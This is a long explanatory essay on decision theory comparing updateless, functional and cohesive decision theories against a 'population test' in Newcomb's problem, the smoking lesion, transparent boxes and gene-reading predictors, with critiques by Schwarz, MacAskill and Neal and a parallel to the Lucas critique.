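A follower of EDT would pay her friend to keep quiet because she knows that hearing the news would change her choice. If she could settle on a policy beforehand and keep to it whatever she heard, she would have no reason to pay. Several decision theorists hold that a rational person does settle on a policy and keep to it. Their theories supply the assumption missing from the population test, that one should follow the best policy even when it is too late to benefit from having it. Three such theories, called updateless, functional and cohesive decision theory, mostly agree with the test about Newcomb's problem. They don't all agree with it about the smoking lesion, so something other than the choice of policies must separate the two problems.

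### Updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes how a computer program *S* should choose its output. *S* receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output *Y*. Dai treats the world as another program, which calls *S* at certain points. *S* works out how the world would run if *S* returned each possible *Y* on input *X*, then returns the *Y* with the best expected result. If some other program always gives the same answers as *S*, its answer changes with *Y* in these calculations.

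*S* never revises its probabilities in light of *X*, so people came to call the theory updateless. Dai's example is a game called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks *S* for $100. On tails, it pays *S* $10,000, but only if it predicts that *S* would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose *S* has $100 and the coin has landed heads. *S* still averages over both ways the coin could have landed, even though paying now looks like a loss. If the predictor is always right, a program that pays ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A program that refuses ends up with $100 either way. *S* therefore pays.

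In the 2009 version, *S* chose an output only for the input it had actually received. In a February 2010 follow-up, Dai had *S* choose a policy, which is a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. This matters when copies of a program receive different inputs and need to coordinate their answers.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor works out what *S* will do, and later *S* does it. One-boxing therefore usually goes with a full box, so *S* takes one box. In the smoking lesion, the world-program settles who has the lesion and who gets cancer without calling *S*. It calls *S* only to settle whether the person smokes, so *S* chooses smoking. The theory agrees with the population test on both problems, as long as *S* does not treat its own output as a sign of the lesion. Dai leaves that to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about what follows from each output, and he says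 how it should work is an open problem.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky was working on a similar idea, which he summarised in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In his example, one calculator on Mars and another on Venus both compute 123 × 456. Someone knows exactly how each is built and set up but hasn't worked out the answer. When she learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she concludes that the one on Venus does too. No signal has passed between them, and an unknown physical cause can't explain the correlation, because she already knew their physical starting states. She didn't know the answer, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it to the causal graph, with an arrow to each display.

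He then treats a person's decision the same way. Her choice is the output of a calculation, and she should choose as though she controlled that output everywhere it occurs, including in a predictor's model of her.

Functional decision theory (FDT) develops this proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it, or if one computes it and the other accurately models it. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. In the notation used earlier, with *F* for the output of the person's decision function, the theory evaluates each option by

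E(*U* | do(*F* = *a*)),

where CDT uses E(*U* | do(*A* = *a*)). In Newcomb's problem, *F* affects both the act and the prediction, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion, *F* affects only whether she smokes. The lesion does not model her, so her chance of cancer is the same for both options, and she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant that is even closer to the population test, in which a person imagines using a different decision function instead of imagining that her own function gave a different output. They point out that the predictor modelled the function she actually has. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would still have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one.

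The population test avoids this difficulty because the lecturer actually changes how people decide, and the predictor then examines those people. But the test covers only people who have heard a lecture, and FDT is also meant to advise people who haven't.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010) reaches a similar theory in *Binding and Its Consequences* through an argument about self-control. He starts with a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she eats infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Whatever she does with the others, eating one more piece can't change whether she eats finitely or infinitely many. Under both CDT and EDT, she should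 therefore eat each piece as it comes, and she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

Eve could avoid this if she could bind herself to stop after, say, a hundred pieces. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that the fault lies in her inability to bind herself, not in the theory she follows. Meacham replies that a person who can bind herself is in a different situation, and doing well there doesn't excuse bad advice in this one. Eve's inability to bind herself doesn't excuse the theory, because a theory could do better without binding by telling people to do what they would have bound themselves to do.

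He calls this cohesive decision theory. It gives each strategy *s*, a complete plan for every decision problem, the value

Σ *C*(*w* : *s*) *U*(*w*),

where *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, and *C* and *U* are the person's initial beliefs and preferences. The colon leaves open how to suppose that she follows the strategy. In the evidential version, *C*(*w* : *s*) is the probability of *w* given that she follows *s*. In the causal version, it is the probability that *w* would come about if she followed *s*.

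The evidential version recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The causal version recommends it only if the person could have influenced the prediction by binding herself. Meacham points out that even a causal theorist who could bind herself would take both boxes if the prediction had been made before she was born.

He doesn't discuss the smoking lesion, but we can apply the formula to it. Suppose a person's initial beliefs match the figures for the population of 10,000. A strategy of abstaining is then just as good a sign of health as the act of abstaining, so the evidential version recommends abstaining, as EDT does. A person who follows this policy gives up $1,000 and gets nothing in return.

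### Conditioning on a policy and intervening on it

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show why this happens. They distinguish two ways of extending EDT to a series of choices. A person can treat only her next act as evidence about the world, or her whole future policy. When there is just one choice, the two methods give the same result. In place of the lesion, Everitt and colleagues use a problem in which a parasite causes discomfort and also makes people want to stroke kittens. A person using either method abstains from stroking them.

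Treating the whole policy as evidence can even make things worse. In a longer version of the problem, the person may meet a kitten later, but first she can pay a doctor to test her for the parasite and safely remove it. She sees the doctor if she treats only her next act as evidence. But if she treats her whole policy as evidence, she notes that she would not stroke a kitten if she met one and takes this as a sign that she is healthy. She then skips the doctor to save the fee, even though the treatment works and she may never meet a kitten.

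Whether intervening solves the problem depends on what one intervenes on. Everitt and colleagues also define an intervention on a policy, which sets each of the person's future acts from outside. They prove that this leads to the same expectations as setting only her next act. Someone who evaluated policies this way would still take both boxes, because the predictor doesn't respond to acts imposed later.

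The intervention has to come further back, at whatever the predictor reads. The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli make room for it. In such a graph, each variable has a second node for the mechanism that settles its value, and the mechanism behind a person's act is her policy. If we leave out the other mechanisms, the problems look like this:

- Newcomb's problem: act ← policy → prediction → contents of the opaque box
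- Smoking lesion: act ← policy ← lesion → cancer

Intervening on the policy removes the arrow from the lesion to the policy but keeps the arrow from the policy to the prediction, which is why the population test separates the two problems. Conditioning on the policy removes no arrows, so the policy is still evidence about the lesion.

| How the person evaluates her options | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
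|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act (EDT) | One-box | Abstain |
| Conditioning on the policy | One-box | Abstain |
| Intervening on the act (CDT) | Two-box | Smoke |
| Intervening on the policy (population test) | One-box | Smoke |
| Intervening on the function's output (FDT) | One-box | Smoke |

### Who changes along with you?

FDT specifies who "everyone" is. When a person imagines deciding differently, she imagines a change only in whatever computes or models her decision function. FDT can therefore conflict with the population test. In the impersonal Newcomb problem, one-boxing cost a group of 500 like-minded people $1,000 each, because they were too few to make one-boxers the majority. If those 500 are the only participants who share a decision function, then under FDT they should take both boxes, while the population test still favours one-boxing.

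In the comments on his 2009 post, Yudkowsky discusses whether members of a small group might exploit this in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They would have less to lose by defecting, because fewer of the people they meet would defect along with them. But if every small group reasoned like this, the groups would together form one large group. A person also couldn't leave a large group on purpose, because its other members would have the same idea.

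FDT can identify the members of such a group only with a graph that shows how far two people's conclusions depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that inferring this graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The population test avoids this problem by stipulating that everyone changes.

In a footnote, Meacham sketches a version of his theory that does cover everyone. The chooser considers the ways of assigning a strategy to every possible person, picks the assignment she most prefers, and follows the strategy it gives her. This resembles the population test, except that different people can be assigned different strategies. In the impersonal problem, a selfish person does best if she takes both boxes and everyone else takes one, which gives her $1,001,000. Each of the others can reason the same way, so they all take both boxes and get $1,000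 each.

Requiring everyone to have the same policy also matters in the smoking lesion. Suppose a woman knows that exactly 2,000 of the 10,000 people have the lesion. Her own chance of having it is 20% whether she conditions on everyone abstaining or on everyone smoking. Here even conditioning on policies favours smoking, because there is no healthier group for her to belong to. This depends on her knowing the total, since otherwise universal abstinence would be evidence that the lesion was rare. It also depends on everyone having the same policy. If people with and without the lesion smoke at the usual rates, independently of one another, then given that she alone abstains and everyone else smokes, her chance of having the lesion is only about 1 in 325. An evidential version of Meacham's theory, applied to everyone, would pick that assignment, so she would abstain.

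### Transparent boxes

The population test also differs from these theories in what it implies after the evidence is in. The clearest example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor puts the million in its box only if she predicts that the person, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. A policy now has to say what to do in each of two situations. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time about people of either kind, the averages are:

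| If the million is there | If it is not | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

If all 10,000 people adopt the policy in the top row, 9,900 of them find the million. The population test strongly favours that policy, and so do updateless decision theory and FDT.

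When one of those 9,900 people sees the money, she can take only the million or take the $1,000 as well. CDT recommends taking both. So does EDT, because she can already see the million, so her choice is no longer evidence about it. If she follows an updateless theory, she leaves the $1,000, because she still evaluates her policy as it looked before she saw the boxes. The population test doesn't apply to her choice, because it ranks only the policies that people might have held when the predictor examined them.

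A strategy already takes account of what a person learns, since it specifies what to do on learning it. Only the evaluation of the strategy ignores what she has learned. Meacham gives this answer to the kind of complaint someone might make about ignoring a million dollars she can see.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for leaving the $1,000. Followers of CDT and EDT would both commit to this if warned early enough, and people who predictably act as if they had made that commitment tend to get rich. A follower of EDT would also pay for a blindfold, just as she would pay her friend to keep quiet. Everitt and colleagues similarly find that evidential decision-makers refuse to look into the opaque box when they are allowed to do so before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational person could expect to lose by learning something, and their theory avoids this result.

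Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the transparent-box problem with one that Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She detects lies with 99% accuracy but can't make him pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that paying her is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes, although many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that people answer differently because of how the stories are told, and mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

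That explanation can also count against them. If people think the man should pay because he owes the driver something, their intuition is about gratitude and doesn't support leaving money behind when nobody owes the predictor anything.

Meacham regards one-boxing with transparent boxes as a counterintuitive consequence of the evidential version of his cohesive decision theory. Another that he mentions involves an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go. The population test could mislead her in the same way, because the people imagined in it keep to the policies they adopt.

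### Schwarz's criticism

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) didn't convince him. He finds some of the theory's advice insane. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin a man by revealing his secret unless he pays her $1, and she rarely threatens people who would refuse. FDT can tell him to refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that the man has already been threatened, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

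A commenter objected in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible and the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible she is, but maintained that in some versions FDT recommends refusing to pay even $1. A calculation supports both claims. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin would cost the man $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a share *e* of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs him $1, and a policy of refusing costs him *e* × $100,000 on average. FDT therefore recommends paying if *e* is above 1 in 100,000 and refusing if it is below, so Schwarz's case requires an extraordinarily accurate blackmailer.

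His next objection applies directly to the population test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of FDT end up richer than followers of CDT. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people we compare. Among people who see the million in the transparent box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. The same is true among people who see an empty box. One-boxers do better overall because more of them see the million. In a comment from January 2019, he accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but denies that this is an adequate test of a decision theory. He thinks it somewhat more adequate to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, though he says he can't prove this.

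The pattern resembles the two towns in the impersonal problem, where two-boxers were richer within each town but poorer overall. But in those towns, a person's policy made practically no difference to which town she lived in, whereas with transparent boxes her policy leads the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Schwarz allows that such effects matter to an engineer deciding what sort of decision-maker to build, but denies that they matter to a person who already has the boxes in front of her. This is the causal theorist's distinction between a reason for a policy and a reason for an act, and the number of rich one-boxers doesn't settle the dispute.

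In 2019, another commenter argued that the cases in which CDT does better are impossible. If the predictor never errs, a follower of CDT will never see the million, so there is no point in asking how much she would gain by taking both boxes. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who sometimes err. Another defender, whom a commenter quoted in 2020, suggested that a man who finds himself being blackmailed may exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, as she works out what the real man would do. His decision would then determine whether she ever makes the threat. Schwarz answered that he is certain he is real. This defence works only if the blackmailer produces something that could mistake itself for the man, and a person can predict that someone will refuse to pay without doing that.

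Schwarz also thinks it matters that FDT's advice depends on more than a person's own policy. In his example, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child. A commenter replied that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because only a follower of CDT seems able to choose a happy childless life. Another argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, since the father's own existence didn't depend on it in the same way. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to *believe* that his father did. The population test gives the same odd advice if "everyone" includes the man's father, and the opposite advice if it includes only people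 who have yet to decide.

A more technical objection is that FDT asks people to imagine something impossible. If a function outputs "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to output anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from an impossible supposition, but they consider the difficulty technical and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz points out that mathematicians also accept that anything follows from a contradiction. If two-boxing is the impossible output, supposing it would imply both that the box is empty and that it is full.

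The comparison with conjectures helps FDT only while a person doesn't know what her function will output. Once she is nearly sure that she will take one box, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect her to be, she has to suppose something she believes is impossible. Schwarz asks why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is false but possible. The population test uses this kind of supposition, so the technical objection doesn't apply to it, but his complaint about population averages still does.

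In 2022, Schwarz wrote that he was puzzled by an example prompted by a reader's question about autopilots. Three pilots steer a plane by majority vote. They have the same information and will reach the same conclusion unless something has gone wrong with one of them. One pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, in which case something probably has gone wrong and landing early would be safest. CDT therefore seems to advise each pilot to vote for landing early, so a crew that follows this advice never reaches its destination, even when nothing is wrong. The population test favours voting to continue, and Schwarz agrees that this is intuitively what the pilots should do.

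### Which commitment to have

Some of this disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that theories like FDT are about which commitments to have, while CDT and EDT are about which acts are rational. The post recommends making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. A person who keeps this commitment will act almost exactly as FDT recommends. She can leave $1,000 in a transparent box because she is committed to doing so, while still believing that leaving it is irrational.

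The post tests this on an extreme case, adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. A woman has to take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. A predictor, now dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box if he predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb, and otherwise left it empty. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She looks into the left-hand box and sees the bomb. According to FDT, she should take that box, even though she will burn to death.

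Suppose a trillion trillion people faced the predictor. If they all had a policy of taking the left-hand box even with a bomb in it, about one would die and the rest would be spared hours of cleaning. If their policy were to take the right-hand box, nobody would die but practically everyone would have to clean. Anyone who accepts a small enough risk of death to save a few hours must prefer the first policy, and the population test also favors it if losses are weighed the same way. Few people would conclude that the woman looking at the bomb ought to take the left-hand box. The commitment reading requires them to agree only that the commitment was worth making and that she was extremely unlucky.

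One commenter, apparently Wei Dai, hoped for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. He thought it premature to accept that people should make their future selves irrational before anyone had ruled out such an account. The author replied that one could instead speak of two sides of rationality, and says in a footnote that the commitment reading ultimately fails because nobody can avoid deeper questions about what is real.

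The post also separates two issues that FDT combines: whether to evaluate policies from before or after the evidence, and how to work out what would follow from each policy. The second issue divides EDT from CDT, and it is the only one on which Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ. A woman who committed beforehand to whichever policy looked best could still commit to never smoking, if she judged policies by what they indicate.

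The commitment reading fits the population test well, since both concern what a person should be like before the predictor examines her. It is less useful to someone who has made no commitment and first hears of the boxes after the examination. The post suggests that this may not matter in practice, because hardly anyone has been making sufficiently accurate predictions about people who had yet to commit themselves, though the predictor in Newcomb's problem has. FDT recommends that she take one box if the predictor modelled the same function she now uses to decide. But if she has only just converted to FDT, and the predictor modelled her old way of thinking without foreseeing the change, the prediction doesn't depend on her new function, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

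## What if the predictor reads genes or group membership?

A predictor can be right most of the time without modelling anyone's reasoning. In William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor may know only whether a person is Scottish or English. She does better than chance, and EDT recommends one-boxing even if her accuracy is just above 50%. But nothing in her method resembles the person's decision, so there is no subjunctive dependence, and FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the intuition for one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

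The population test requires only that the boxes would have different contents if people had a different policy, so the predictor doesn't have to model anybody. We can't tell from a predictor's track record whether the contents would differ.

### A predictor who reads a gene

A forum post, *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, describes a predictor who looks only at people's DNA. In this scenario, a study has found that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and one-boxers lack it. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box for anyone without the gene.

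Suppose that half of 10,000 people have the gene, that 99% of them take both boxes, and that 99% of the others take one.

| | With the gene (box empty) | Without the gene (box full) | Share who find a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 50 | 4,950 | 99% |
| Two-boxers | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |

An ordinary predictor who is right 99% of the time would produce the same frequencies in an evenly divided population, so EDT gives the usual figures of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But if the lecturer persuades everyone to take one box, 5,000 people will still have the gene and 5,000 boxes will still be empty. The average payoff is $500,000 if everyone one-boxes and $501,000 if everyone two-boxes. The population test therefore favours two-boxing, for the same reason it favours smoking in the smoking lesion.

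The post's author expected most readers to take one box, and asked how the case differed from the smoking lesion. One commenter, who would take one box and not smoke, answered that neither case differs from Newcomb's problem, since a disposition to one-box is also a past cause of the choice. Another post, *Did EDT get it right all along?*, also defends one-boxing in medical versions of the problem, though it reports that most people on the forum, including Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, favour two-boxing in them.

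The commenter is right that genes and dispositions both come before the choice, but people who change their policy thereby change their disposition and not their genes. Another commenter illustrates this with programs as the players. Each program's code contains a variable called TMP3, which is usually "true" in programs that one-box. Rewriting the rest of the code to make a program one-box will change the predictor's prediction if she works out what the whole program does, but not if she reads only TMP3.

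It also matters how the predictor came to read this particular gene. One commenter points out that if she picked a gene at random, and it happened to go with two-boxing, nobody's policy affects the boxes. But if she looks for the commonest gene that goes with two-boxing, people's policies help to determine which gene she reads. Suppose 3,000 people share one gene and reason alike, while 1,000 others have a different gene and always grab both boxes. If the 3,000 two-box, theirs is the commonest such gene, so she leaves their boxes empty and they get $1,000 each. If they one-box, she reads the grabbers' gene instead, and the 3,000 get $1,000,000 each. (If everybody took one box before she began her search, there would be no such gene to find, and the story doesn't settle what she would do.)

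### A being that implants lesions

We can also change the smoking lesion case so that who has the lesion depends on people's policies. Suppose a being examines the inhabitants before birth and implants the lesion in those it predicts will smoke. It is right about 99% of smokers and 99% of abstainers. The lesion no longer makes anyone want to smoke, but it still causes cancer 99% of the time, and people without it still have a 1% risk.

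| Policy | Lesions | Cancer cases | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone smokes | 9,900 | 9,802 | $20,800 |
| Everyone abstains | 100 | 198 | $980,200 |

The population test now favours abstaining, although smoking is as harmless as before. An adult who follows CDT would still smoke, because by then she either has the lesion or doesn't.

The being examines people before they are born, when nobody has a policy yet, so lecturing adults would come too late. The change would have to be in something the being can take into account at that point, such as a local custom of abstaining that the unborn will grow up with, and it would save only the next generation.

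MacAskill uses a similar pair of cases against FDT. In the first, some physical process both inclines people to one-box and puts the money in their boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends smoking in the lesion case. In the second, an agent puts in the money instead, after looking at the process to see whom it will incline to one-box. Here FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that adding an intermediary should change FDT's advice. He adds that if the process were gradually made more like an agent, a tiny physical change would at some point reverse that advice.

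This is less of a problem for the population test. If the process is a gene, an agent who merely reads it makes no difference, because the same boxes are full whichever policy people adopt. Suppose, though, that the agent reads the policies of a share *m* of the population and the genes of the rest, with 99% accuracy about policies. Universal one-boxing is then better than universal two-boxing by

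*m* × $980,000 − $1,000 per person.

The verdict changes when *m* is about 0.00102, or ten people in 10,000. The two policies are worth the same at that point, so it hardly matters which one people adopt.

Someone who has heard about the predictor's record but not her method can also use the formula. A commenter on the gene case suggested assigning probabilities to the possible methods and calculating an expected value. If *m* is the probability that the predictor reads everyone's policy, and otherwise she reads everyone's genes, universal one-boxing has the higher expected value when *m* is above about 1 in 980.

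### Predicting from what similar people chose

Neal describes a predictor who sorts people into categories and finds out how often people in each category take one box. She might sort them by place of birth, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. In one of his examples, four fifths of people belong to a category where 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a second category where 55% do.

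| | First category | Second category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Two-boxers | 7,600 | 900 | 8,500 |
| Full boxes | 1,108 | 2,000 | 3,108 |

If she predicted whatever most people in a category do, she would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, she fills every box in the second category and a random 13.9% of the boxes in the first. She is then right 77% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers.

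Some evidence suggests that a method like this could work. Neal discusses an experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% of them took one box. The program didn't exist, but the experimenters later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These accuracy rates are probably too high, because the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people.

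A participant who doesn't know her category can treat her choice as evidence about it. In Neal's example, 73% of one-boxers and 11% of two-boxers belong to the second category, so the expected value under EDT is about $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. If she knew her category and how the predictor treated it, she would learn nothing more from her choice. Neal makes this point about a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Such students nearly always take both boxes, so a contestant who is one can work out before choosing that her box is empty. Even EDT would then recommend taking both.

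Suppose the predictor collected her data last year and the lecturer persuades everyone this morning. She still fills 3,108 boxes, because the new policy isn't in her records. If everyone now takes one box, her accuracy falls to 31%. Next year she collects new data and finds that everyone in both categories chooses alike.

| | Everyone one-boxes | Everyone two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions from old data | 3,108 full boxes, average $310,800 | 3,108 full boxes, average $311,800 |
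| Predictions from new data | 10,000 full boxes, average $1,000,000 | No full boxes, average $1,000 |

The test favours two-boxing by $1,000 in the short run and one-boxing by $999,000 in the long run. But Neal's participants play only once, so those who switch to one-boxing today lose $1,000 each, and the gain goes to those who play next year. Next year's players could do better still by taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 each, but then the boxes would be empty the year after. As with the impersonal predictor, one person's policy has almost no effect on what the predictor learns.

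The long-run result also depends on how the predictor uses the new data. Suppose the lecturer persuades 99% of each category instead of everyone. If the predictor goes by the majority's choice, she still fills every box. But if she must be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, as Neal requires, the categories no longer help her, because they don't differ in how their members choose. If she fills a share *p* of the boxes at random, she is right about *p* of the one-boxers and 1 − *p* of the two-boxers, so her accuracy is equal only if *p* is one half. She would also fill half the boxes if 99% of each category took both boxes, so the test would favour two-boxing even in the long run.

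### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar problem when they used past data to advise governments. In those data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the reduction would not last. Once people expected higher inflation, they would allow for it when they set wages and prices, and unemployment would rise again.

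Robert Lucas made the general point in his 1976 article *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, though he acknowledged that the idea was not entirely original. According to *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), policy makers can't rely on a relationship estimated from data to persist once they adopt a policy to exploit it. Lucas reasoned that the equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, and that people decide differently when they expect a different policy. According to *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, the standard method of the time changed the policy without letting people's expectations respond.

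In Neal's example, the predictor's expectations are the ones that take time to adjust. Her 77% accuracy comes from a population that had not heard the lecture. Assuming it would stay at 77% after everyone switched to one-boxing would be the mistake Lucas described. Her accuracy would fall to 31% at first and later rise to 100%.

The same question arises about the 99% accuracy in the standard problem, which the calculations for universal policies held fixed.

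| What the predictor uses | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy if everyone one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's policy | 99% | 99% |
| A gene | 99% | 50% |
| Categories, with old data | 77% | 31% |
| Categories, with new data | 77% | 100% |

Even in the first row, the assumption needs some defence. The predictor might recognise lifelong one-boxers by a cautious manner that recent converts lack, which would make her less accurate about the converts. But if she is equally accurate about converts to either policy, the test still favours one-boxing whenever she is right about more than 50.05% of them. So the important assumption is that she responds to the new policy at all.

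Neal's predictor must first deal with a version of Lucas's problem. People's choices may depend on how accurate they think she is, so she can't measure their choices under one announced accuracy and then announce another. Like the impersonal predictor, she has to try out figures on deceived samples until one matches the accuracy that people's choices allow. Neal concedes that this might never succeed. People who think she is 70% accurate might choose in a way that allows only 65%, people who hear 65% might allow only 60%, and so on down to 50%. He thinks this unlikely because he sees little reason for people to become less predictable when they think the predictor is less accurate.

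The forum post *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* raises this issue for Newcomb's Soda, where 90% of the people who chose each flavour of ice cream had drunk the matching soda. It argues that this figure applies to a new participant only if earlier participants knew what she knows and could commit themselves as she can. It adds that if they had all made binding commitments and the figure was still 90%, EDT would recommend committing to chocolate.

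A commenter replied that the figure could not have stayed at 90%. People who firmly follow a decision theory would choose the same ice cream whichever soda they drank, so if many participants did this, the correlation would mostly disappear. Suppose there are 10,000 participants and half drink each soda. If they all follow their cravings, 10% of those who eat vanilla have drunk the soda that brings the million. If half of the participants commit to vanilla beforehand and the rest follow their cravings, that share is 37%. If everyone commits to vanilla, it is 50%, the same as everyone's chance of getting that soda. This assumes that the sodas don't influence which theory people follow.

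### When nobody chooses the other way

A lecturer who persuaded everyone to take one box would break Neal's condition that a proper Newcomb problem must include people who choose each way. Nobody could then observe how often two-boxers find an empty box.

The predictor's record is then weak evidence of her skill. Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first saw no mystery in a predictor who was right 90% of the time, because he wrongly assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes.

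Something similar happens when everyone one-boxes. A predictor who reads policies with 99% accuracy fills 9,900 boxes, and so does one who ignores the players and fills 99% of the boxes at random. Someone who grew up in this population and had only its records couldn't tell which predictor she faced, or whether one-boxing had anything to do with the money. A few exceptions would be enough to find out. If 100 people were disposed to take both boxes, the first predictor would fill a box for about one of them and the second for about 99.

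Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ in whether the total number of full boxes or cancer cases changes when everyone chooses differently. The loss of the correlation can't be what separates them, because it also happens when everyone abstains. If a critic objects to EDT only because following its advice would destroy the evidence for that advice, the same objection applies to one-boxing.

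Losing the correlation doesn't undermine the test either. If everyone took a vaccine and the disease died out, nobody could compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones any more, but the vaccine would still have caused the improvement. People would know this from earlier trials and from how the vaccine works. Likewise, the test relies on what people already know about the predictor, and they can apply that knowledge to a population that would no longer provide evidence for it.

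It does limit the test's uses. The test can't reveal how a predictor works, and people who have all adopted its recommendation can't use their own results to check whether it was right. In a milder version, only 100 two-boxers would switch to one-boxing, and the population would still contain both kinds. A predictor who reads policies would fill 98 more boxes, and one who reads genes would fill no more than before, so the milder version agrees with the full test about both. But it would miss the long-run effect in Neal's example, because a predictor who goes by the majority in each category won't fill the boxes in the first category until more than 3,600 of its two-boxers have switched.

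## What if the lesion decides which policy a person adopts?

The population test assumes that a lecturer could talk everyone out of smoking without changing anyone's arteries. That is harder to imagine if the lesion determines which policy a person adopts. Suppose everyone with the lesion adopts a policy of smoking, everyone without it adopts a policy of abstaining, and everyone follows their policy. The number of people with the lesion and the cancer rates are the same as before.

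| | People | Cancer cases | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers (all with the lesion) | 2,000 | 1,980 | $11,000 |
| Abstainers (all without it) | 8,000 | 80 | $990,000 |

The averages are the same as for two-boxers and one-boxers who face a 99% accurate predictor. A defender of EDT can no longer say that, whatever she decides, 20% of the people who decide as she does have the lesion, because here either all of them have it or none do. The lecturer can't get everyone to abstain either, because in this story nobody can persuade people with the lesion to do so.

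### The alien implant

The forum post *Alien Implant* describes a case like this. Autopsies reveal a black box, apparently made by aliens, in each dead person's brain. Each box has a dial that points to A or B. Everyone whose dial pointed to A smoked and got cancer, and everyone whose dial pointed to B neither smoked nor got cancer. The box causes cancer by a simple physical mechanism when set to A, but not when set to B. The author enjoys smoking but would rather give it up than get cancer.

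The story leaves open whether the aliens predicted people's choices and set the dials to match, or whether the dials cause the choices. The author adds that a box might do both, as a kind of interface between brain and machine. One could estimate the probability of each before deciding. The author dismisses this as what Yudkowsky calls a "ritual of cognition", and thinks that anyone who cares only about the outcome will not smoke.

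A commenter objected that the answer depends on whether there is a forecaster. If there is, you could save people by teaching them Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, because the forecaster would foresee that they would give up smoking, and their dials would point to B. If everyone gave up, nobody would die, just as everyone gets rich if everyone takes one box. Without a forecaster, the share of people who will die is fixed. If you could escape cancer by abstaining, someone else would have to get it to keep the total the same, which doesn't happen.

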